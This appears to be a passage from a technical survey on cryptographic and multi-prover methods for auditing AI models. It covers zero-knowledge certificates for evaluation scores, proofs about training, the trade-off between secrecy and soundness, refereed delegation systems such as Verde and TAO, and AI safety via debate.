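Opinions differed on how much this matters. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, found the paper exciting as theory but did not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the affected programs are still highly contrived. In *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out that the ideal models behind the security proofs can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure.

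An audit is more exposed to this attack than many other uses, because the developer may supply the program as well as the proof. Khovratovich and colleagues conclude that any security guarantee would have to depend on how a program is written, not only on what it computes. An auditor therefore can't rule out the attack by checking that the developer's program gives the right outputs. The auditor would be safer generating the program from a public description of the model's architecture, or sending live challenges and giving up the public certificate.

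### Zero-knowledge certificates for evaluations

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) combines these parts into a certificate for a model's score. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge argument that the prover has the evidence for its claim, and it requires no back-and-forth with the verifier. The developer converts its model into a form the proof system can handle, runs it on a test set, and produces one proof for each input. Each proof includes the output and a hash of the secret weights, so anyone can check that the same model produced all the outputs.

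The developer can publish the certificate in two ways. The simpler is to bundle all the proofs together. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a bundle covering every test image was less than 100 megabytes. But the bundle reveals all the model's outputs, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. The developer can instead publish a further proof that all the individual proofs are valid and that the outputs give the stated score. This hides the outputs but requires more computation, and someone has to check that the program calculating the score is correct.

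Revealing the individual outputs lets the public discover problems that a single certified score would not show. For example, a facial recognition system can have high overall accuracy and still perform much worse on some groups. The certificate reveals the model's general architecture whether or not the outputs are revealed.

South and colleagues suggest that when the model later answers users, the developer could reply immediately and prove the answer afterwards ("predict, then prove"), or prove only the answers that users challenge. A certificate for a public data set such as MNIST may still mean little, because the developer could fit its model to the test set beforehand.

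Proof systems in 2024 differed greatly in the size of model they could handle. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) lists about 250,000 weights for the toolkit that South and colleagues used, which accepts almost any kind of model. It lists 81 million for ZKML, which took about an hour to prove one run of GPT-2, and 13 billion for zkLLM, which was built specifically for language models and graphics processors and took less than 15 minutes.

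By 2026 Solberg's system could handle models with 32 billion weights, and FlashProve could handle models with 400 billion. FlashProve is Anthropic's system, so its speeds are best read as company figures until outsiders reproduce them.

Such systems make a public certificate for the 3% claim feasible. Suppose the developer commits to its model, a beacon selects 3,506 inputs for a public generator, and the developer proves every answer, so nobody has to rely on a spot check. At Solberg's speed and price, with each prompt and its answer totaling at most 4,096 tokens, the proving would take about 90 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $224. The proofs would fill about half a terabyte, and anyone checking them all would need about 18 hours on one processor core.

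Half a terabyte of proofs is much larger than the short certificate that theory allows. South and colleagues describe adding a proof that all the others are valid, which would reduce the size but increase proving time. A developer that wants to keep its model secret would also need a zero-knowledge system instead of Solberg's. If people have to judge which answers are harmful, the public must either trust the judges or re-score a sample of the answers.

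### From answers to training

A certificate about a model's answers doesn't show how the developer trained it, which matters when a rule depends on the data or computing power used in training. Methods for proving claims about training are less developed. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, VeriLoRA, a system for checking a low-compute form of fine-tuning, takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step for a model with 13 billion weights. A full training run has a very large number of steps, each spread across thousands of processors.

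Existing systems also prove a whole-number version of the computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this for answers but not for training, where the aim is to show that particular hardware carried out particular operations. They propose that the developer commit to its data, starting weights and procedure, publish Merkle roots of intermediate results while training runs, and later prove randomly chosen steps in the original floating-point arithmetic.

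Commitments alone would not show that the training took place, since a developer could commit to a consistent record of an invented run. The proposal therefore has an auditor's device record the traffic between machines. It also requires the processors to give exactly repeatable results. The researchers estimate that this repeatability adds 1.6% to 8.2% to the training cost, and that the developer's total extra cost is 2% to 10%, not counting the proofs. Other researchers had earlier estimated the overhead of proving training at a factor of about 500,000.

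The total is an estimate for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working demonstration to take about three years, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design so far covers only initial training, not reinforcement learning. It also covers only models that use all their weights for every token, which excludes many recent large models.

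## Why secrecy and certainty cannot both be unconditional

A developer that treats its weights as a trade secret wants them to stay secret from everyone, including people with much faster computers in 2050. An auditor wants a certificate that no developer could have obtained by cheating, however much computing power it had. Cryptography can give either party an unconditional guarantee, but for most claims about secret weights it cannot give one to both.

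### One bit in a commitment

The conflict already appears when a developer commits to a single bit, such as 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. *Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) describes two schemes based on RSA, a standard encryption method that anyone who can factor large numbers can break. Both use a number n that is the product of two secret primes. In practice n has about 600 digits, but the examples below use n = 33, so all arithmetic wraps around at 33.

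In the first scheme, the developer picks a random number x that is odd for a 1 and even for a 0, and publishes x³ mod n. If n is 33 and x is 7, the commitment is 343 mod 33, which is 13. No other number from 0 to 32 gives 13, so the developer can never claim that it committed to a 0. But anyone who cubes all 33 numbers will find the 7 and learn the bit. With a real n, this search would take far too long.

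In the second scheme, the auditor picks a secret number x and publishes y = x³⁷. To commit to a bit b, the developer picks a random r that shares no factor with n and sends

C = yᵇ · r³⁷.

Suppose the auditor picks a secret x = 2 and publishes y = x³⁷ = 29, with all arithmetic modulo 33. The developer commits to a bit b by choosing a random r and sending yᵇ × r³⁷. A commitment to 0 with r = 5 is 14, but so is a commitment to 1 with r = 19, because 19³⁷ is 13 and 29 × 13 is 14. Every commitment has exactly one opening to each bit, so even an auditor that tries every number learns nothing about which bit the developer chose. But a developer with unlimited computing power can find both openings and choose between them later. With a large modulus, an ordinary developer would have to break RSA to do this, because dividing the opening to 0 by the opening to 1 gives x.

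The developer has to check the exponent in this scheme. If it were 2 instead of 37, the auditor could choose y so that commitments to 0 are squares and commitments to 1 are not, then use the factors of n to tell them apart.

No commitment scheme can guarantee both secrecy and certainty unconditionally. Suppose a commitment to 0 reveals nothing, even to an auditor with unlimited computing power. Then some choice of random bits must open the same commitment to 1. Otherwise the auditor could try every choice, find that none works, and conclude that the committed bit is 0. A developer with unlimited computing power can run the same search, find those random bits, and change its answer to 1.

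Letting a commitment leak a little information about the committed bit hardly limits the developer's ability to change it. Let ε be the total variation distance between commitments to 0 and commitments to 1. Committing to 1 never produces a commitment that cannot open to 1, so committing to 0 produces one with probability at most ε. A developer with unlimited computing power can therefore switch a 0 to a 1 with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is 1%, the developer can switch at least 99% of the time. Reducing the developer's success rate to 1% requires an ε of at least 99%, and then an auditor with unlimited computing power can guess the bit correctly 99.5% of the time.

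Damgård and Nielsen point out that the argument extends to any conversation between two parties, because each sees everything the other sends. It does not apply when the channel is noisy or more than two parties take part, and the arrangements in later sections rely on these exceptions. Sending quantum particles instead of ordinary messages does not by itself avoid the problem.

### The same limit for proofs

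Zero-knowledge proofs need not use commitments, but even without them they are unlikely to make both secrecy and certainty unconditional for every NP statement. Fortnow's *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge* (1987) and Aiello and Håstad's *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Languages Can Be Recognized in Two Rounds* (1991) showed that if every NP statement had a statistical zero-knowledge proof, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

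Fortnow's idea is to run the simulator on a false statement. The simulator has to produce realistic transcripts only for true statements, so on a false one it may produce nonsense or transcripts in which the auditor rejects. Either result shows that the statement is false. It may instead produce transcripts in which the auditor accepts. No real prover could do this reliably, because the proof is sound. The simulator can do it only because it knows the auditor's coin tosses when it picks the prover's messages. The messages therefore contain information about the coin tosses, which a prover with unlimited computing power can extract.

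In the graph isomorphism protocol, the clue is the shuffled graph. If the two original graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled graph reveals the auditor's coin toss, and naming the result of the toss is the one-bit proof that they are not isomorphic.

A statistical zero-knowledge proof that certain statements are true can be turned into a short interactive proof that the others are false. For satisfiability, this would give a proof with a constant number of messages that a formula has no solution. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos had shown that such proofs would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Aiello and Håstad added that the true statements would also have two-message proofs. Researchers later found an error in Fortnow's argument. Håstad (1993), in *Perfect zero knowledge in AM ∩ co-AM*, noted that his paper with Aiello then contained the only published proof of either result.

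The limit depends on these premises:

- The proof is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. Fortnow notes that his result does not cover provers limited to polynomial time, so it does not rule out arguments.
- The proof keeps its secret from an auditor with unlimited computing power. The limit applies even if it does so only when the auditor follows the rules.
- An efficient auditor exchanges messages with a single prover.
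- The method works for every NP statement.
- The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. Nobody has proved this, but the theorem needs no cryptographic assumption.

### Claims that escape the limit

Some claims have enough special structure to allow both guarantees. *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP from Any One-Way Function* (Nguyen, Ong and Vadhan, 2006) describes commitments that depend on the claim and need to hide only if it is true and bind only if it is false.

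When the claim is that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can commit to a bit by sending a shuffled copy of the first graph for 0 or the second for 1. If the graphs are isomorphic, the copy reveals nothing about the bit. If they are not, the copy matches only one of them, so no prover can open the commitment as both 0 and 1. The developer needs secrecy only when its claim is true, and the auditor needs binding only when the claim is false, so the two requirements never conflict.

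An audit can include claims of this kind. Suppose two regulators hold separate commitments from one developer and want to know whether they contain the same model. The developer has committed to each bit of the weights as yᵇ·r², using an n whose factors only it knows and a y that it has proved is not a square. Two commitments to the same bit then multiply to a square, and commitments to different bits do not. The developer can prove that a product is a square with a protocol that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Take n = 33 again and a product of 16, which is 7²:

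1. The developer picks a random number, say 5, and sends its square, 25.
2. The auditor tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the developer sends a square root of 25, which is 5. On tails, it sends a square root of 25 × 16, which is 5 × 7, or 2 after wrapping around.

If the product were not a square, no developer could answer both requests, because dividing the answers would give a square root of the product. The auditor therefore catches a false claim with probability at least 1/2 in each round. If the claim is true, the auditor sees only a random number and could have generated the whole exchange without the developer.

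This proof guarantees both secrecy and certainty unconditionally, but the commitments do not, because anyone who factors n can read the weights from them. The commitments also take up about 4 terabytes for a model with a billion 16-bit weights.

The protocols of Couteau and colleagues avoid the conflict between secrecy and certainty for a different reason. The auditor can run the model itself, so the evidence isn't hidden. In a spot check, an honest developer's messages are scores that the auditor could compute by evaluating the same 14,023 prompts. The messages therefore reveal nothing to an auditor that could make that many evaluations, and the soundness is unconditional. But the auditor must be sure that it is querying the right model, and if it cannot see the weights, checking this raises the same conflict again.

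### The two compromises

For most claims about a secret model, either the developer or the auditor has to accept a computational guarantee. In 1986, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave zero-knowledge proofs for every NP statement, with unconditional soundness but computational secrecy. In 1988, Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau gave arguments with perfect secrecy but computational soundness. If someone breaks the cryptography, the 1986 approach could reveal the developer's secrets, while the 1988 approach could let the developer prove a false claim.

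| | Proof with computational secrecy | Argument with perfect secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Bind everyone | Hide from everyone |
| A developer breaks the cryptography during the audit | It still cannot pass a false claim | It can pass a false claim |
| An outsider breaks it years later | The outsider can read the weights from a recording | The outsider learns nothing about the weights |
| The developer breaks it years later | It still cannot reopen its commitments | It can open old commitments to a different model |

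In theory, neither compromise needs a stronger assumption than the other. Cryptographers already knew how to build the proofs from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nguyen and colleagues showed that the same assumption is enough for arguments with statistical secrecy, but the number of rounds in their protocol grows with the size of the problem. Collision-resistant hash functions, a stronger assumption, reduce the number of rounds to a constant, and Damgård and Nielsen note that they also lead to much more practical commitments.

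### Which guarantee has to last longer

Nguyen and colleagues give a reason to prefer unconditional secrecy. A developer can attack soundness only while the auditor is sending its challenges, so the auditor needs protection only against computers that exist at the time. But anyone with a recording of the audit can attack its secrecy at any later time, using whatever computers exist then.

A large quantum computer could factor n quickly. If someone builds one in 2040, they could read the weights from a recording of a 2026 audit that used the first RSA scheme. If the audit had used the second scheme, they couldn't learn the weights from the recording, and the 2026 verdict would remain valid because the developer had no such computer at the time.

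The argument weakens when people rely on the audit for many years. Suppose an insurance company's certified model rejects a customer's claim in 2027, and the customer sues in 2040. The court asks the company to open its commitment and show which model it used. If the commitment is only computationally binding and the company now has a quantum computer, it can open the commitment to a different model built to justify the rejection. An unconditionally binding commitment would prevent this.

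A public certificate that uses the Fiat-Shamir method has a similar weakness. Once its cryptography fails, anyone can forge a certificate and backdate it. A reliable record of when each certificate appeared would expose the forgery, but it would not stop a developer from opening a genuine old commitment to a different value.

Weights may also lose commercial value within a few years, which would reduce the harm if they leak in 2040. But they can contain personal information from the training data that may stay sensitive for a lifetime.

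Soundness is easier to repair than secrecy. Before an old scheme becomes unsafe, the developer can commit to the model again with a newer scheme and prove that both commitments contain the same model. No one can restore secrecy this way, because others may still have copies of the old recording. This favours unconditional secrecy for most audits, provided someone makes sure developers renew their commitments in time. Unconditional binding is better when a commitment may be needed as evidence long after the developer has stopped maintaining it.

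The choice also determines how far ahead the parties have to predict which problem sizes will stay hard. Damgård and Nielsen warn that a problem can be hard in theory and still be easy at the sizes people use. With unconditional secrecy, the auditor needs a problem size n that is safe until the commitment expires or the developer renews it, whereas with unconditional soundness, the developer needs an n that is safe for as long as the secrecy of the weights matters.

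The auditor's signature on a certificate can also become forgeable over time. *On the Existence of Statistically Hiding Bit Commitment Schemes and Fail-Stop Signatures* explains how *fail-stop signatures* offer some protection. A forger with unlimited computing power can produce a signature that passes the usual check, but it will almost certainly differ from the one the auditor would have produced. The auditor can use the two signatures to prove the forgery. The auditor cannot disown its genuine signatures this way unless it breaks the scheme.

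### Hiding the test questions as well

An auditor may also want to keep its prompts secret, because it could then use them several times. Luck and colleagues warn that an auditor cannot safely reuse prompts the developer has seen.

Suppose a developer may try up to ten models and learns only that the previous one failed. Its plan for all ten attempts is then independent of the hidden prompts, so the auditor can treat them as ten models fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a single set of 5,348 prompts keeps the total probability of a misleading result to at most 2.5%. Using a fresh set for each model would take 53,480 prompts for the same joint guarantee.

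To do this, the parties would need secure multiparty computation, with the weights and prompts as the secret inputs. Two parties alone cannot compute general functions this way with unconditional security, even if both follow the protocol.

A single prompt is enough to show why. Let b be 1 if the auditor's test includes the prompt and 0 if it does not. Let a be 1 if the model's answer to it is harmful and 0 otherwise. The auditor should learn a × b, which is the score if the prompt is in the test and zero if it isn't. The developer should learn nothing. Then:

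1. The developer must not learn b, so for each value of a, the conversation must have the same distribution whether b is 0 or 1.
2. When b is 0, the auditor must not learn a, so the conversation must have the same distribution for both values of a.
3. The conversation therefore has the same distribution in all four cases. Even when the prompt is in the test, the auditor cannot tell a harmful answer from a harmless one.

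The auditor's private coin tosses do not help, because they contain no further information about a. Small leaks help only a little. If each distance in steps 1 and 2 is at most 1%, the two distributions that matter when b is 1 are at most 3% apart. An auditor that considers both scores equally likely could then guess correctly at most 51.5% of the time.

The obstacle does not affect every function. If both parties want to know whether their bits are equal, the result reveals each party's bit to the other anyway, so they can simply exchange bits.

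The single-prompt problem is easy to solve if one side's guarantee is only computational. The auditor picks a number n whose factors only it knows and sends C = yᵇ·r² modulo n, where y is not a square and r is random. The developer replies with Cᵃ·s² modulo n, where s is also random. The reply is a square unless a and b are both 1, and the auditor can check this using the factors. The developer cannot feasibly find b without them. When b is 0, the reply is a random square whatever a is, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power learns nothing about a.

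This division suits an audit rather well, because the test questions need to stay secret only until the auditor retires them, while the weights may need protection for decades. A real audit would also need a proof that the developer used its committed model, since a dishonest developer could set *a* to 0.

### When a person does the scoring

Every NP statement can be proved in zero knowledge if one side accepts a computational guarantee. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that this does not hold in general when a claim depends on an outside source, such as a human judge or a laboratory test. Its example is a company that wants to prove that its AI-designed drug molecule passes certain tests without revealing the molecule.

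The proof uses a table with one row for each possible molecule and one column for each of m tests. Each entry is a random bit, with 0 for a pass. The company claims that some molecule passes every test, but keeps secret which one. With 2ᵐ rows, about 37% of such tables have no molecule that passes every test.

A dishonest company can then pick a row at random, pretend that all its entries are zero, and otherwise behave honestly. If the auditor never looks at that row, it cannot distinguish this from a table in which the row really is all zeros. It must accept the real zeros and reject the pretended ones, so it has to look at the row. An honest company's auditor must also look at the row, and it has to know the molecule to request those test results.

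The result holds even if the company has limited computing power and the auditor may work for much longer than the tests take. It also holds for a weaker kind of secrecy that protects only the complete secret. Adding a rival prover does not help. If both provers know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it, and if only one does, the original argument applies to the other prover and the auditor together. But the proof assumes that test results are random and independent, so it may not apply to particular claims about real judges.

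Digital signatures remove the obstacle. For the 3% claim, a judge could sign each answer together with its score. The developer would then prove in zero knowledge that its committed model produced the answers, that every score has a valid signature, and that the total meets the cutoff. The auditor would not need to see the answers. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this approach works for every such computation if collision-resistant hash functions exist.

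The auditor has to trust the judge to sign only genuine scores and keep the signing key safe, and the judge still sees the answers. A human judge may also score the same answer differently on a second reading, so the developer could submit it several times and use the most favourable score, unless the judge keeps a record.

### What the scores reveal

A zero-knowledge proof still reveals the claim itself. A pass-or-fail result gives the auditor at most one bit of information about the model. The exact number of harmful answers among 3,506 gives at most 12 bits, and a full list of scores gives about 680 bits if 3% of the answers are harmful and the scores are independent.

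Even a few bits can be sensitive if the auditor chooses the questions. Suppose one audit finds 105 harmful answers to 3,506 prompts, and a second audit omits one prompt and finds 104. The auditor then knows the answer to the omitted prompt was harmful, even though both proofs were perfectly zero knowledge. An unusually high score on passages from a particular book may also suggest that the developer trained the model on it.

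Hidden questions make this harder to prevent, because the developer can't tell when two test sets are nearly identical. It could require a proof that the auditor drew the prompts from an agreed distribution, reveal only whether the score meets the cutoff, and limit the number of audits.

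## Two competing provers

In the protocols described so far, the auditor faces one developer and has to catch any lie alone. This becomes much easier if a second party also knows the truth and wants to expose lies. For example, a rival company could repeat the developer's tests. Computer scientists have studied competing provers since the 1980s, usually assuming that at least one is honest and that the auditor doesn't know which. Each prover may hear everything the other tells the auditor, so nobody has to keep them apart.

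### Finding the disputed step

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) uses competing provers to check long computations, an approach called refereed delegation. Both provers run the same program. If they report different results, their runs must diverge at some step, and the auditor only has to find that step and repeat it.

In a run of a million steps, the computer's state after each step is the full contents of its memory. The provers agree on the first state and disagree on the last.

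1. The auditor asks both provers for a hash of the state after step 500,000.
2. If the hashes match, it continues with the second half of the run. If they differ, it continues with the first half.
3. It repeats this at the midpoint of the remaining part until only one step is left.

Each question halves the range of steps, so 20 questions are enough, and each prover sends 640 bytes of hashes. The auditor might find that the provers agree on the state after step 693,146 but disagree on the state after step 693,147.

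The auditor then carries out step 693,147 itself. A single step reads and changes only a few memory cells, so if each hash is the root of a Merkle tree, the provers can open just those cells. The auditor computes the new root to see which prover, if either, was right, and an honest prover always wins.

This guarantee is computational, because a prover that could find collisions in the hash function could agree on a hash and then open it to different memory contents. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), adds a statistically sound protocol for a class of highly parallel computations. This protocol needs one round, whereas all one-round protocols then known for a single prover were only computationally sound.

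### Disputes over neural networks

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. Here the state includes all the weights, and hashing it takes about 15 seconds for a model with eight billion weights, so the provers save only some of the states. If they compare 100 saved states per round, three rounds are enough for a million training steps, because 100³ is a million. They have to rerun about 1% of the training to produce the intermediate states and need a few terabytes of storage for a model of that size.

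After finding the disputed training step, the auditor looks for the first operation in that step, such as a matrix product, on which the provers disagree. Repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

Two honest provers must get exactly the same numbers, or the search may end at a harmless rounding difference. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that makes different processors add numbers in the same order, but it was limited to 32-bit arithmetic and one graphics processor per prover. It roughly doubled the time needed to run Llama-3.1-8B and added 126% to the time for a low-compute form of fine-tuning. Two provers together therefore use about four times the computing time of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues estimated that cryptographic proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original run, but the gap has since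 narrowed. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead allows small rounding differences. One provider runs the model and posts a commitment to the result, which becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set period. The procedure added only 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, not counting the work of anyone who reruns the model to look for errors.

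After a challenge, the parties narrow the dispute to one operation and check whether its result is within a permitted error. The limit on that error can come from the rules of floating-point arithmetic or from measurements on several types of processor. The measured limit is 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models. When the researchers attacked Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded under the looser limit and none did under the tighter one. But enforcing the tighter limit requires a vote by a committee with an honest majority, a stronger assumption than one honest prover.

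Refereed delegation also became the basis for blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism, which use it for ordinary programs. The computational overheads given here for neural networks come from research implementations.

### Scoring one answer instead of 119

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends the approach to models that the auditor can query but whose workings it doesn't know. The paper's simplest method applies directly to the 3% claim. The auditor draws 3,506 prompts and asks both provers to score the model's answers. It accepts the scores where the provers agree. At the first disagreement, it scores that answer itself and from then on uses only the scores of the prover that was right.

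If one prover is honest, every score the auditor uses is correct, because a score both provers agree on is the honest prover's score, and the honest prover wins the first dispute. The only remaining source of error is an unrepresentative sample.

| | Auditor alone | One prover, with spot checks | Two provers, one honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the sample | 3,506 | 14,023 | 3,506 |
| Answers each prover scores | none | 14,023 | 3,506 |
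| Answers the auditor scores | 3,506 | 119 | at most 1 |
| Maximum chance that a bad model passes | 2.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

The method assumes that each answer has one correct score, but human judges can disagree. Suppose 316 answers in the sample are harmful (9%), and the cutoff is 6.5%. A dishonest prover has to report 89 of them as harmless for the model to pass. Suppose also that the honest prover's judges disagree with the auditor's on 35 other answers, and the dishonest prover correctly guesses how the auditor's judges score those. The provers then disagree on 124 answers, and the dishonest one matches the auditor's judges on 35 of them. An auditor that checks one disputed answer at random would side with the dishonest prover 28% of the time. If it checks 21 at random and sides with the prover that matches its judges more often, that chance falls below 2%.

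### Choosing the better of two models

The main task in *Refereed Learning* is to choose between two models, h₀ and h₁, that try to predict the same thing. The correct answers, called the ground truth, may be expensive to obtain. For example, checking a prediction of how two proteins interact can require making the proteins and examining them under an electron microscope.

Let L(h) be the model's loss, which here means the probability that it is wrong on a random input. The auditor outputs a choice ρ, either 0 or 1, and the protocol must satisfy

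Pr[ L(h_ρ) ≤ α·min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η ] ≥ 1 − β.

This guarantee must hold whichever prover is honest and whatever the other one does. The multiplicative error α limits how many times worse the chosen model may be than the better one, the additive error η allows a fixed difference, and β is the probability of failure. Suppose the two models are wrong 0.1% and 0.5% of the time. With α = 1 and η = 1 percentage point, either model is acceptable. With α = 1.5 and η = 0, only the first is acceptable, because the chosen model may be wrong at most 0.15% of the time.

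A purely additive rule can also weaken the incentive to improve a model. If an auditor can't distinguish losses that differ by less than a percentage point, a developer whose model is wrong 1% of the time gains little by making it perfect.

With only additive error, an auditor working alone needs on the order of 1/η² ground-truth answers. A protocol adapted from Goldwasser and colleagues' work on PAC verification reduces this to 1/η with one prover, which has to supply on the order of 1/η² answers. With two provers, the auditor can draw 1/η² inputs and settle one disagreement with a single ground-truth answer, as in the 3% example. For η = 1%, ignoring constants, the auditor needs 10,000 ground-truth answers alone, 100 with one prover and 1 with two.

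The provers can save work too if the auditor also allows some multiplicative error. Only inputs on which the models disagree help to decide between them. For yes-or-no predictions, exactly one model is wrong on each such input. Let a be the probability that only h₀ is wrong, b the probability that only h₁ is wrong, and c the probability that both are. If h₁ is worse by more than a factor of 1 + ε, then

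b + c > (1 + ε)(a + c), so b > (1 + ε)a.

The better model is therefore wrong on less than 1/(2 + ε) of the disagreements. For ε = 0.5, this bound is 40%, and by Hoeffding's inequality, 150 randomly chosen disagreements are enough to identify the better model with 95% probability.

If the auditor also allows an additive error of 1 percentage point, the choice matters only when the models disagree on more than 1% of inputs. At a 1% disagreement rate, about 15,000 random inputs yield 150 disagreements on average, and the provers need the ground truth for only those 150.

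### Exact totals and trustworthy samples

If no additive error is allowed, the disagreements may be so rare that random inputs almost never include one. The provers could search for them, but a dishonest prover would pick examples that favour its preferred model. Canetti and colleagues solve this with two tools.

Certifiable sum finds the exact total of a function t over all 2^d inputs of d bits, as follows:

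1. One prover claims a total for all the inputs and a total for each half of them.
2. The auditor checks that the two halves add up to the claimed total.
3. The other prover names a half whose total is false, if there is one.
4. They repeat this within that half until one input is left, and the auditor evaluates t on it.

The provers then swap roles. If a total is false, the total for at least one half is also false, so an honest rival can always lead the auditor to a false value. A dishonest rival can't discredit an honest prover, because all of the honest prover's totals are true.

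This method resembles the binary splitting of Couteau and colleagues, except that in their version the auditor chooses the half at random. In the earlier example with eight prompts, the auditor might have found the false total only one time in four, whereas with an honest rival the auditor is certain to find it. For 2⁴⁰ inputs, about a trillion, the auditor needs 40 rounds for each prover and two evaluations. The method needs no cryptography and has no chance of error, provided one prover is honest.

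Certifiable sample draws a random input from a distribution that neither prover can influence. Suppose the models disagree on three inputs, listed in a fixed order, whose probabilities given a disagreement are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The auditor draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.7. The running total of the probabilities is 0.5 after the first input and 0.8 after the second, so the second input is the correct sample. The provers name it, and the auditor uses certifiable sum to confirm the running totals.

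To choose a model, the auditor samples disagreements this way, obtains the ground truth for them, and picks the model with fewer errors. The chosen model's loss is at most (1 + ε) times that of the better model, except with probability β. The sample size is on the order of 1 + 1/ε², no matter how rare the disagreements are.

If the provers can find the ground truth themselves, the auditor needs only one query in total, whether to the ground truth, one of the models or the distribution. Otherwise the auditor has to obtain the ground truth for the whole sample. According to Canetti and colleagues, an auditor with a single prover would need the ground truth for almost every possible input to reach comparable precision.

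When errors vary in size, one large error can outweigh many small ones. The auditor therefore gives more weight to inputs where the two predictions are far apart, since at least one prediction must be far from the truth. The guarantee weakens from a factor of 1 + ε to 3 + ε.

### What an honest rival cannot fix

These results assume the auditor can obtain the ground truth for any input it chooses and look up how likely that input is. Without either ability, the auditor needs at least on the order of 1/η samples.

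To see why, suppose one of the two models is perfect and the other differs from it on only one input, which has probability η. The dishonest prover behaves exactly as an honest one would if the other model were perfect. If the auditor sees only random inputs with their correct answers, it can't tell the provers apart until that input appears. If η is 0.1%, the auditor needs at least 333 samples to choose correctly two times out of three. A similar argument applies if the auditor can obtain any correct answer but doesn't know the distribution.

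Nobody knows the exact probability of each prompt a user might send, so an auditor that uses real prompts has to allow some additive error. A public prompt generator avoids this problem, because every random string is equally likely.

The provers' work may also be infeasible. If two models differ only at secret points among 2^d inputs and the provers can only query them, finding such a point takes on the order of 2^d queries. Canetti and colleagues show that reading the models' code does not help in general. Any logical formula can be turned into two versions, one that also requires its first variable to be true and one that also requires it to be false. One version is picked at random as the ground truth, and the protocol is used to decide which version is better.

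- If the formula has a solution, the two versions differ somewhere. Only the chosen one has zero loss, so the protocol must pick it at least two times out of three.
- If the formula has no solution, both versions are always false, and the protocol can only guess.

Repeating this shows whether the formula has a solution, so provers that could always do their part quickly would give a fast method for deciding satisfiability. Most researchers believe no such method exists.

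Some simple models avoid this obstacle because each depends on only a few known input bits, so the provers can try every combination of them. But a language model's answer can depend on every word of a long prompt, so the protocols that allow additive error are more realistic for the chatbot in the 3% example.

### When neither prover is honest

If both provers give the same false scores, the auditor sees no disagreement and accepts the scores. In Verde, if all the provers are dishonest, the auditor exposes all but one and accepts the remaining prover's false result.

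This can happen without the provers conspiring. Arun and colleagues warn about related faults, such as two providers using the same data centre. In an audit, both provers might use the same program to judge harm and so miss the same harmful answers. An auditor can protect itself by adding the 119 spot checks, which work even if both provers lie. The checks require a larger sample, and they increase the judging time from five minutes to about ten hours.

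Opposing interests may partly replace honesty, but they can also lead both provers to lie. Suppose the developer reports 200 harmful answers as harmless, and a competitor reports 200 harmless answers as harmful. An auditor that checks one disputed answer at random is equally likely to catch either prover, and would then trust the other's false list. Canetti and colleagues suggest asking the losing prover to name a false score in the winner's list, which the auditor can check with one more evaluation. The auditor then knows that both lists are false, but still has no reliable one.

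Canetti and colleagues argue informally, without a theorem, that large rewards for winning and harsh penalties for provable lies would make honesty the best strategy. As evidence, they mention a commercial application that uses refereed delegation to keep competing provers truthful, and cite Verde. Arun and colleagues, who wrote Verde, report an implementation and tests, and list incentives among the unsolved problems.

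Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, designed payments for two provers that care only about their profit after computing costs. With these payments, both provers report the correct result, and the verifier doesn't have to check anything. But a developer may earn far more from a false certificate than an auditor could pay it for honesty, so the penalties would have to outweigh that gain.

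The second prover also needs access to the model. This is easy to arrange for open models, which Yao and colleagues have in mind, but a developer that guards its weights is unlikely to give them to a competitor. It might let an independent laboratory act as the second prover, but the guarantee would then depend on the laboratory's honesty.

### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. Debate is meant to help people supervise work they can't check unaided. As in refereed delegation, the judge examines only a small disputed part. For example, if the provers in an audit disagree about whether a long program is harmful, they could narrow the dispute to a few lines.

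The original proposal assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Such debates can settle any question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, but so can an interactive proof with a single unlimited prover. Competition therefore does not let an auditor check more kinds of ordinary computation, though it helps with computations that consult a human judge. Single-prover proofs such as sumcheck turn a computation into polynomials, which is not generally possible with human judgments. Two debaters can instead identify one judgment for the auditor to check.

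*How to Avoid Debate* shows that one prover is also enough in some of these cases, if the result still holds when a few judgments are wrong or if the outside source has a simple algebraic structure. Human judgment is unlikely to have such a structure.

Real AI systems have limited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently. This method covers a narrower range of problems than the original proposal.

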